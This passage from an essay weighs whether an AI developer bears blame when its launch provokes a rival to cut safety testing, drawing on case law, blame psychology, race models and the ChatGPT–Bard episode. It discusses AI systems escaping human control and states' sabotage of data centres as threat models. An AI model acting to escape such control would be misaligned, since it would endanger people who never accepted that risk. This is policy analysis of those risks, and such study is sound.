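McFadden argued that the crash would have happened without him, because Sulgrove was already driving dangerously. Witnesses had seen Sulgrove hit a curb and weave through traffic before the two cars met. But Allbee held that the trial judge could reasonably find that Sulgrove became faster and more reckless once he was competing, and that the accident would not otherwise have happened. A developer accused of provoking a rival would probably make McFadden's argument, often with good reason, since the rival may have been cutting corners for months. The developer's responsibility would depend on how much worse the rival's conduct became after the launch and whether the accident would have happened without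 that change.

McFadden's lawyer also claimed that McFadden had started to slow down before the crash. Allbee treated withdrawal as evidence about causation, not as an absolute defence. If one racer slows down and the other notices but keeps driving recklessly, the second driver's choice may relieve the first of liability. McFadden would have had to withdraw within the 1,126 feet between two crests of a hill, which a car travelling at 80 miles an hour covers in less than ten seconds. Allbee quoted an earlier civil ruling that a racer cannot "turn his liability off like a light switch". By analogy, a lab that alarms a rival and then announces a pause has a better defence if the rival heard the announcement in time to restore its tests.

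Pennsylvania judges still disagree about what counts as a direct cause. In 2014 one of them dissented in a drunk-driving case, Justia's *Com. v. Spotti, R*, because he thought the driver was a substantial but not a direct cause of the victims' injuries. Iowa now has a separate felony for unintentionally causing a death while drag racing, listed in the Iowa Legislature's *Homicide and Related Crimes*. Neither state's approach would make an ordinary AI launch a homicide, because both courts required reckless or unlawful conduct as well as causation. Jones and Allbee considered almost the same behaviour and differed mainly over how much a criminal court should care that the other driver chose to take the risk.

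### Marchers and a heroin supplier

English judges have been more willing to trace blame no further back than the person who chose to react. In the early 1880s the Salvation Army held processions in Weston-super-Mare, Somerset, and a group called the Skeleton Army opposed them. Local magistrates put up a public notice about a riotous assembly, which an MP read into Hansard, the parliamentary record, in 1885. The Salvation Army marched anyway, and the magistrates found its leaders guilty of unlawful assembly.

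In June 1882 two High Court judges, Field and Cave, reversed that decision in *Beatty v Gilbanks*. They accepted that people are responsible for the natural consequences of their actions, but held that other people's unlawful violence was not a natural consequence of a lawful march, even if the marchers knew it would happen. The Spectator's *The Law and the Salvation Army* (1882) reported Field's view that many public bodies marched with bands and banners and could legally do so. Nobody had claimed that there would have been a disturbance if the Skeleton Army had left the marchers alone. Within days, according to Hansard, an MP asked the Home Secretary how he would undo the effect of an earlier letter to magistrates about restraining the processions.

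The judges assumed that the marchers could predict the violence, so "natural" cannot mean "predictable" in this decision. The ruling makes more sense as protection for people who are exercising a right. Without it, the Skeleton Army, like Ferzan's bully, could have closed the streets to anyone it disliked. But in *Wise v Dunning* (1902), English judges upheld an order binding over a Protestant preacher in Liverpool to keep the peace, because his insults to Catholics were likely to cause disorder. The crowds he provoked acted as freely as the Skeleton Army, though he had behaved worse than the marchers.

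A developer could argue that a launch is as lawful as a procession, and that rivals who react by cutting their tests are the ones at fault. The comparison is limited because the mob attacked the marchers themselves, who wanted only to be left in peace, whereas a reckless competitor endangers third parties. Those third parties might reasonably ask whether a company's choice of launch date needs as much protection as a citizen's march.

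The strictest English decision is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy supplied heroin to a man who injected himself and died. The Court of Appeal asked the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if someone freely takes the drug himself. The Lords answered "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never" and quashed Kennedy's conviction. The Court of Appeal repeated that answer in a later judgment published by The National Archives.

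The Lords relied on Hart and Honoré and on the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. Williams accepted that urging someone to act may make the act much more likely, but denied that it causes the act in the sense that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. On this view, Lab A's launch would not have caused a cut to Lab B's tests in that sense, even if it had made the cut 99% likely.

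The "never" in *Kennedy* applies only to informed and responsible adults. *State v. Marti* (1980) involved a death outside that category. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of a man who had loaded a gun for a suicidal and obviously drunk woman and put it within her reach. *Kennedy* also concerned someone who chose to risk his own life, whereas people injured by an untested model have usually made no such choice.

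A flat rule can be useful even if it describes blame incorrectly. Juries can apply it without estimating how likely a stranger was to inject himself, and people can know in advance when they risk prison. Blomberg rejects such a rule in morality but allows that it may be justified in law. Judges are often open about the difference. Mosk described a legal duty as the result of policy considerations, including the convenience of a rule and social judgement about where a loss should fall. Allbee likewise treated legal causation as largely a question of how far the policy of the law should extend responsibility. A court could therefore clear Lab A because claims about provocation are too hard to try in court, and we would learn almost nothing from the ruling about whether Lab A had behaved well.

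### Proving the link and dividing the bill

In a civil case, people injured by Lab B's model would normally have to prove that the accident probably would not have happened without Lab A's launch. This requires a probability above 50%, but in the invented figures it is only about 42%.

Suppose investigators then discover that Lab B did cut its tests. There is a four-in-seven chance that it would have kept them without the launch. Cutting tests makes an accident five times as likely, so full tests would have prevented four in five of the accidents that follow a cut. The chance that this accident would not have happened without the launch is therefore 4/7 × 4/5, or about 46%, and the victims still lose. If the investigators can also show that the missing test would have caught the fault, the chance rises to four in seven, or about 57%.

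Courts are often reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone, so even 57% might not be enough. The victims would want messages in which Lab B's managers explained why they had dropped the test. They would also want Lab A's forecasts, which could show, as Steele's testimony did in *Weirum*, that the defendant knew how others were likely to react.

If the victims prove their case against both labs, the court may let them collect the full damages from either lab (joint and several liability) or make each lab pay only its own share (several liability). The difference would have mattered to the family in *Weirum*, because a 19-year-old driver was much less likely than a broadcaster to have $300,000.

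Defendants with money object to joint and several liability for the same reason. In 2002 a witness told the Pennsylvania General Assembly that the rule left taxpayers paying the shares of uninsured or underinsured drivers. Under a 2011 change to Pennsylvania law, a defendant usually owes the whole amount only if it bears at least 60% of the fault. In the example of a $100 million accident, where Lab B had only $30 million left, Lab A would pay $59 million if the jury put its share at 59% but $70 million at 60%, even though its guilt would be almost the same. The legislature chose a threshold that courts could apply easily and that would spare minor wrongdoers from paying for everyone else.

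California's AB 316, passed in 2025, prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a developer can still blame a rival's decision. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, requires member states to ensure that a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. Under this rule, Lab B could not use Lab A's launch to reduce its own liability. But the directive would help the victims sue Lab A only if Lab A's own product was defective and caused their injuries.

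### How ordinary people judge such cases

Jurors decide many civil and criminal cases, and psychologists have studied how ordinary people react to similar facts. In most of these experiments, participants read short stories and rate how far each character caused the outcome or deserves blame. In *Intervening Causation and the Mitigation of Responsibility for Harm* (1981), Frank Fincham and Thomas Shultz tested ideas from Hart and Honoré. Their participants held a person less responsible for harm when someone else's voluntary act came between that person's act and the harm.

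In *Judgments of Cause and Blame* (2008), David Lagnado and Shelley Channon separated several features that occur together in real cases. They described chains of events with bad endings, varying where each event came in the chain and whether it was an intentional act, an unintentional act or a physical event. Participants rated intentional acts, and events near the end of the chain, higher for both cause and blame. A second experiment also varied foreseeability, and participants rated acts higher on both measures when the results were highly foreseeable.

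People would probably be lenient towards Lab A at first, because a launch comes early in the chain of events leading to an accident and the developer seldom wants an accident. They might become less lenient if they learned that Lab A had predicted what Lab B would do. Frowe would consider that prediction more important than Lab A's distance from the accident.

It is less obvious why Lab B's wrongdoing should affect what people think Lab A caused. *Causal Superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) found that when one agent breaks a norm, people tend to see another agent as less of a cause of the result. The effect also appears where nobody does anything wrong. In one experiment, Alex wins a game only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. The coin lands heads and the dice total 12. People thought the coin contributed less to his win if he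 had needed more than 11, a 1-in-36 chance, than if he had needed more than 2, a 35-in-36 chance, even though the coin was equally necessary both times.

Kominsky and colleagues attribute this to what people imagine could have happened instead. Heads seems sufficient to win if the dice were almost certain to come up high enough, but seems to have contributed much less if a high enough roll was very unlikely. The effect depends on both events being necessary, and it disappeared in stories where either alone would have been enough.

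Lab A's launch leads to an accident only in combination with Lab B's decision, so people would probably treat the launch as less of a cause if that decision was improper or surprising. In an industry where everyone cuts tests after a competitor's launch, the decision would still be improper but no longer surprising, and it is hard to say which would matter more. People also treat a coin flip as less of a cause because of a dice roll, even though neither can be blamed. The same habit of thought may be at work when they excuse a provoker, which is a reason not to read too much into the result.

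Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun tested the idea of a fixed amount of responsibility more directly in *Responsibility Is Divisible by Two, But Not by Three or Four* (2011). They asked people to express each person's responsibility as a percentage. The percentages added up to about 100 when two people were involved, but to more than 100 with three or more. Blame can hardly work like this, because if Lab B's guilt reduces Lab A's, it should do so whether or not a third lab took part. When American jurors have to divide fault, the court tells them to make the shares total 100%, so one cannot tell from a verdict whether they believe the amount is fixed.

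The provoker's intentions can also affect how much people blame the responder. In *Manipulating Morality* (2015), Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw described people who did something wrong in circumstances that someone else had created. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less only when the other person had intended exactly what the wrongdoer did. Phillips and Shaw traced this to a belief that the other person was controlling the wrongdoer, and found that a simple shift of blame to that person did not explain the result. People might therefore blame Lab B's managers less if Lab A had launched to make them drop their test, but probably not if Lab A had merely expected them to.

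People also act on such judgements when it costs them money. *Shifting the Blame* (2012), by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, describes an experiment in which one player could split 20 points equally among four people, give 9 each to himself and a partner and 1 each to the other two, or let the partner choose between these splits. Someone who had lost out could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the partner chose the unfair split, he received most of the punishment and the first player received little. Delegating a decision is different from alarming a competitor, and the first player may have hoped that his partner would be fair. But many of those who delegated presumably knew that a partner who stood to gain 4 points was likely to choose the unfair split.

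Some of this leniency seems to be a mistake by people's own standards. In one case from *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), by Neeru Paharia, Karim Kassam, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, a drug company either raises the price of a medicine itself or sells the rights to another firm, which raises it. People who read only one version judged the company less harshly when it worked through the other firm. This difference disappeared when people compared the versions side by side. On reflection, they cared about indirectness only to the extent that it suggested the company had less knowledge or control.

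Jurors and newspaper readers normally hear only that Lab A launched a model and that Lab B then skipped a test. They have no matching case, in which Lab A ran the same risk with its own product, for comparison. Paharia and colleagues' participants were most lenient towards the company that left the harm to someone else when they also saw only one case.

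## Models and experiments on how rivals react to a lead

The calculations for Lab A assumed that Lab B has a 30% chance of cutting its tests if Lab A doesn't launch and a 70% chance if it does. If the launch raised the chance of Lab B cutting its tests only to 32%, it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of an accident, and Lab A would bear little responsibility. Economists have modelled when a rival speeds up in response to a lead, and a few researchers have tested the idea in experiments with people.

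### Best responses

A player's best response is the choice that leaves it best off, given what the other player does. Suppose Lab B's payoffs, in invented units, are these:

| | Lab A holds back | Lab A launches |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B tests fully | 3 | 0 |
| Lab B hurries | 4 | 1 |

Lab B does better by hurrying in both columns. If Lab A's payoffs have the same pattern, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs hurry and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Now suppose that hurrying while Lab A holds back is worth only 2 to Lab B, perhaps because its managers fear an accident. Lab B would then test fully if Lab A held back and hurry if Lab A launched. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

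In the prisoner's dilemma, Lab A's launch hurts Lab B but does not change what B does, so on the definition used here A has not provoked B. In the assurance game, B hurries because A launched. A developer that defends its launch by calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore making the factual claim that its rivals would have hurried anyway.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. That case treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which could not happen if they were certain to race already. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster, which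 matter because a lab that thinks hurrying is likely to end in disaster has less reason to hurry alone.

Real labs also choose how fast to go, not just whether to hurry. Economists call the labs' choices strategic complements if one lab's speed makes extra speed more valuable to the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes extra speed less valuable. The lab that is behind responds to a lead by speeding up in the first case and easing off in the second.

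### Racing to the Precipice

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the idea and describes the resulting race to the bottom, in which a firm cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to do the same.

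Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the stronger leads by Δ. The chance of a disaster is then

1 − Δ ÷ *e*

or zero if the lead is larger than the enmity. To see why, suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The other team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ ÷ *e*, so that is the most safety the leader can afford.

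At full enmity, a team with a capability of 0.9 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1 against a team with 0.8, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. Against a team with 0.2, it can maintain 0.7, and the chance falls to 30%. In this model, a leader that shrinks its lead by publishing its methods makes the race more dangerous.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising result was that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In one case, two teams are complete enemies, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster averages about 67%.

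This does not necessarily count against releases. A release reveals capability, but mainly to rivals, since a lab normally knows its own strength already. In the model, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. The team with 0.9 therefore chooses 0.45, leaving a 55% chance of disaster. Once both capabilities are public, the chance rises to 90% if the rival has 0.8 but falls to 30% if the rival has 0.2. The average over all possible pairs stays at 67%. At full enmity, then, learning about each other's capabilities makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, without raising the average risk.

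A lab that reveals a huge lead may discourage its rival, while one that reveals a narrow lead gives both sides a reason to cut corners, so the most impressive launch is not always the most provocative. The model is less helpful for understanding harm caused by a rival that responds to a launch, because in these examples the stronger team always wins and its own AI causes the disaster. It fits a case where Lab A cuts its tests because Lab B is close behind better than one where Lab B causes an accident.

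### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan studies a longer race among three labs. It runs from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A further 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

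Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, so a month's delay can reduce the total hazard. Gan asks how large that reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay, and calls the answer a hurdle. For a lab in the race, it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, a year's head start over a rival makes a lab's odds against it 2.5 times as good.

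If one rule bound all three labs, the hurdle would be *r*. A lab that slows down alone faces a higher hurdle for two reasons. It bears the whole loss from its own delay but reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard, which raises the hurdle from *r* to *Nr*. It also gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, which raises the hurdle further. Gan calls the difference between the hurdle in the race and the hurdle under a common rule the "racing wedge".

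| | Hurdle | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher when labs race than when they follow a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize lowers it by 63 points, or about 91% of the gap, but this share depends heavily on which of the two causes Gan removes first. If each lab first has to count all the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33% while the contest continues, and ending the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, ending the contest closes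 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, for an average of 44%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability and chose the value of κ that would make them do so, without measuring how strongly real labs want the prize. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race. The 91% depends on the assumption about computing power, so someone who doubts that labs would race that hard has no reason to accept it.

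### Whether caution or speed spreads

Gan also calculates what happens when one lab slows to the pace of the common rule and its rivals are free to respond. The rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If they hadn't responded, it would have been about 61% by Gan's formula. So the lab's own restraint accounts for about 14 points of the 18-point drop, and its influence on its rivals for only about 4.

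In Gan's main case, a small change in one lab's pace doesn't change its rivals' pace, because two effects cancel out. When one lab speeds up, the others become less likely to win, so they have less to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to hurry. But finishing a month sooner also improves their odds by less than it did when the race was even. With three labs, the first effect is larger only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times as much. If it were worth less, a lab that sped up slightly would make its rivals slow down slightly.

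Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about the influence of caution. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, explains that if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every company better off. In the paper's abstract, the researchers claim only that commitment devices improve welfare in some environments.

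A lab's commitment to pause has to be convincing, because the lab could keep training in private, and a rival that suspects this would be foolish to relax. The commitment would be more believable if the lab signed a contract with penalties or let outsiders monitor its computing power. By the same logic, a launch that convinces rivals that a lab will keep moving fast may speed them up, even if the launched model takes few of their customers.

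Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. Each firm in that region can truthfully say that the others forced it to deploy. The same paper finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. That is a reason to make racing labs pay for accidents even if philosophers disagree about how much blame the labs deserve.

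The models differ on whether an extra competitor makes things worse. In Gan's main case, labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more risk. But in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn finds that once there are at least two competitors, adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, everyone dies if a dangerous activity crosses an unknown threshold. Polborn also developed the Chicago model with two other economists, so the disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about the danger rather than from rival schools of thought.

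*Racing to the Precipice* and Gan's model also conflict over openness. In *Racing to the Precipice*, sharing methods makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the lead. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. The results differ because Gan's labs share everything continuously, whereas a lab that publishes one set of methods brings its rivals closer without ending the race. Gan accepts that real releases come with delays, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. He also cites a 2026 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information increases the danger therefore does not hold in general.

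Helping rivals with safety can also lead them to move faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive for every lab would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. At higher levels of productivity, speeding up cancels up to about a third of the benefit. In the earlier example, Lab A could lend Lab B its testing tools for $200,000 and prevent an expected loss of $4 million. Even if Lab B then took more risks and cancelled a third of that benefit, the loan would still prevent more than $2.6 million in expected losses.

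### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an experiment in which pairs of players, each representing a company, competed in a simple race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

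Unsafe choices also paid slightly more in each round, but they exposed the winner to the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and people who took bigger gambles in a separate task weren't significantly more likely to choose it. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

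When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. In the simpler statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The payments for each round do not explain this, because choosing Unsafe earned an extra 1.4 units whatever the opponent did. Players may have been trying to keep up in the race, or they may just have answered one aggressive move with another.

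The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%, which is barely significant at the usual 5% level. Without adjustment for each player's first move, the increase was about 27% and not significant. After a player had chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that players hurry when their rivals do, but only weak evidence that they hurry because a rival is ahead.

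As the researchers acknowledge, each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so even the copying may not be cause and effect. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment could not compare people who were racing with people who were not. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident at Lab B could injure people outside the company. Its managers might be more or less careful with other people's lives than players were with their own £2.

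Researchers also can't simply replace the players with AI models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game in races of two to five players. The models had no common strategy, and adding players did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe choices. Some models could recite the rules but not keep track of the race, and describing the same game differently could change what they chose. If a developer asks a chatbot how a competitor will react, the answer may therefore depend more on the wording of the question than on the competitor.

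### Sabotage instead of speed

A government that fears a foreign lead in AI can try to stop the leader as well as catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that states would try to stop the leader. A state with sole control of AI far beyond human ability could dominate every other state, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone could suffer, so rivals would have a powerful reason to prevent either outcome. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* likewise treats the first state to gain such an AI as a threat to the existence of all the others.

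Hendrycks and his co-authors describe escalating options that states would have against a rival's bid for AI dominance, from spying and covert interference with training to cyberattacks on data centres and finally missiles. They think no state can safely make such a bid, because every state can foresee this response. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres far from cities and letting states verify what their rivals are doing.

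The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike before the rival succeeds and guess how close the rival is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that a state could easily miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power, or attack a project that was nowhere near one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made a broader case against deterrence by sabotage in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025).

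Defenders of the theory can reply that an uncertain threat can still deter, but governments may not find it frightening enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their own AI. A government willing to run that risk might also risk having a data centre attacked. RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled states that weigh the advantage of being first against the dangers of AGI, and concluded that their incentives would continue to favour acceleration. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting views on when the danger is greatest. One possibility it discusses is the period before AGI, when states would have most trouble judging what their rivals had.

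A public launch may alarm a foreign government, but it also lets that government replace some of its guesses with evidence. A government that can test a rival's model may find it less powerful than its own spies had feared.

### When the attacker has warned you

Suppose a government announces that it will sabotage any foreign data centre used to train a model above a certain size. Lab A trains one anyway, and the attack kills several technicians. Lab A can't claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

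But a warning does not by itself make Lab A responsible for the attack, just as the bully's threat in Ferzan's example does not oblige the woman to stay at home. Responsibility depends on whether the activity was wrong before anyone threatened to stop it. Suppose a man keeps lighting fires against a wall he shares with his neighbour. If she warns him that she will knock the torch from his hand, and does, he is mainly to blame for his bruised fingers, because he was already endangering her before she warned him.

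Some AI projects might resemble the fires. If a lab trains a system that it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of escaping human control, it endangers foreigners who never agreed to the risk, and their government has a real complaint. An ordinary commercial model does not endanger them in this way, and a government that bombed the data centre running it would be behaving like the bully. *Superintelligence Strategy* is about bids for dominance, so it offers little support to a state that attacks a company for launching a better chatbot.

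A warning can still change how much each side is to blame. Someone who was already acting wrongly has less excuse after ignoring a fair chance to stop. The state that issued the warning also takes on more responsibility, because it may now feel obliged to attack to keep its credibility. If threatening to attack raises the probability that it does so from 10% to 40%, the threat accounts for 30 of those 40 percentage points. This does not reduce Lab A's responsibility for going ahead when it knew the risk was 40%, because blame isn't a fixed amount for the two to divide.

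Even if the lab's project was reckless, the technicians and the people who live nearby threatened nobody. A company that hears such a threat and then builds beside a city, when a remote site would have cost only slightly more, fails to protect those people, even if the threat is outrageous. Choosing the more alarming of two launches when the other was nearly as good would be a similar failure.

### Lab A's forty points

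The experiment suggests a smaller reaction than the one assumed for Lab B. If B had a 30% chance of cutting its tests without a launch by A, a launch that had the same effect as falling one more step behind would raise that chance to about 37%. If B reacted to the launch as players did to an opponent's Unsafe move, the chance would rise to about 50%. Nobody knows how many steps a launch is worth, so neither figure is a real estimate.

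In the comparison, a stronger reaction from B raises the expected cost of an accident by $40,000 for each percentage point it adds to B's chance of cutting its tests.

| Assumed reaction | Rise in the chance that B cuts its tests | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One step further behind | 7 points | $0.3 million |
| Copying an Unsafe move | 20 points | $0.8 million |
| Original assumption | 40 points | $1.6 million |

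The planned launch is worth $1 million apart from this risk, so even with provoked harm counted in full, it is worthwhile if the reaction is smaller than 25 points.

Lab A cannot learn from any of the models which side of 25 points it is on. In the models, labs pursue a known prize and respond in the way that serves them best, and the size of the response depends on the numbers the modelers choose. The experiment's players made their own decisions, but they made them alone and within two minutes. In a company, engineers can object to a plan and lawyers can delay it, and a government has still more people to consult and more ways to respond. Lab A would learn more about Lab B by finding out what B did after A's last few launches.

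## What competitors and governments did after particular releases

Google, OpenAI and several governments have reacted to other developers' releases, and their reactions give some idea of how a real Lab B behaves. Timing alone is weak evidence that an announcement was a reaction, because companies and officials announce things almost every week. On 21 January 2025, the day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI and its partners joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Reporters had been writing about a project of that name since March 2024, so the timing doesn't show that the announcement was a reply to R1.

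A memo or statement in which a competitor or government names the release is much better evidence, particularly if managers wrote it for their own staff. Even then, the competitor or government may already have been planning to do the same thing, or its reaction may have hurt nobody.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best players, four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind never sold the program, so the matches were releases only in the loose sense that they showed what it could do. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The plan included closer cooperation between civilian researchers and the armed forces.

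The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. The best evidence for this is Paul Mozur's July 2017 report in the New York Times that two professors who had advised the Chinese government thought Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on the country's politicians.

China's State Council had already listed AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. The US government published its own AI strategy in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials another reason to write one. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie only eight weeks before China released its national AI plan in July 2017, probably too late to have inspired a document that needed the agreement of many ministries. Lee Sedol's defeat may have helped supporters of AI in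 Beijing get more money or an earlier date, but nobody has shown that there would have been no plan without it.

The harm is even harder to trace. Chinese police use AI for surveillance, for example, but we can't blame DeepMind for any of it without knowing what the police would have bought if AlphaGo had lost.

### ChatGPT, Bard and a wanted reaction

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, Nico Grant and Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's managers had declared a "code red". A memo and an audio recording obtained by the reporters showed that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to deal with the threat from ChatGPT. In January 2023 Grant described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products that year. He also reported that Google had set up a faster route through its ethics reviews, called the Green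 Lane, and intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI.

Google already had a chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had announced its language model LaMDA in 2021 and let small groups of the public try it in 2022, but held back from a wider launch. ChatGPT therefore probably affected when Google launched and how cautious it was, more than whether it would launch at all.

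Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. According to a later New York Times article by Nico Grant and Karen Weise, two Google reviewers had recommended in March that the company not release Bard yet. People familiar with the review said that Jen Gennai, who ran their team, removed this recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added some risks to the review. Grant and Weise, who drew on internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former Google and Microsoft employees, concluded that ChatGPT's success had made both companies more willing to take risks with their own ethical guidelines.

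Of these episodes, this one is closest to the case of Lab A and Lab B, because a rival's launch apparently led a company to weaken a check on its own product. Unlike that case, it involves no known accident. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees who tested Bard had received dangerous advice about scuba diving and landing a plane, but nobody has shown that a user followed such advice and was hurt. Google's own shareholders suffered the clearest loss. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value.

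On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft wanted Google to react. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before, so neither the new Bing nor Nadella's remark can have caused that announcement.

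Nadella meant to provoke Google into competing, which is what companies are supposed to do. There is no evidence that he wanted Google to override its reviewers, so his position differs from that of Blomberg's informer, who told the truth in order to get a man killed. His remark matters more for foreseeability, because a company that publicly hopes to make a rival react can hardly claim afterwards that it never expected the rival to hurry.

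### DeepSeek R1

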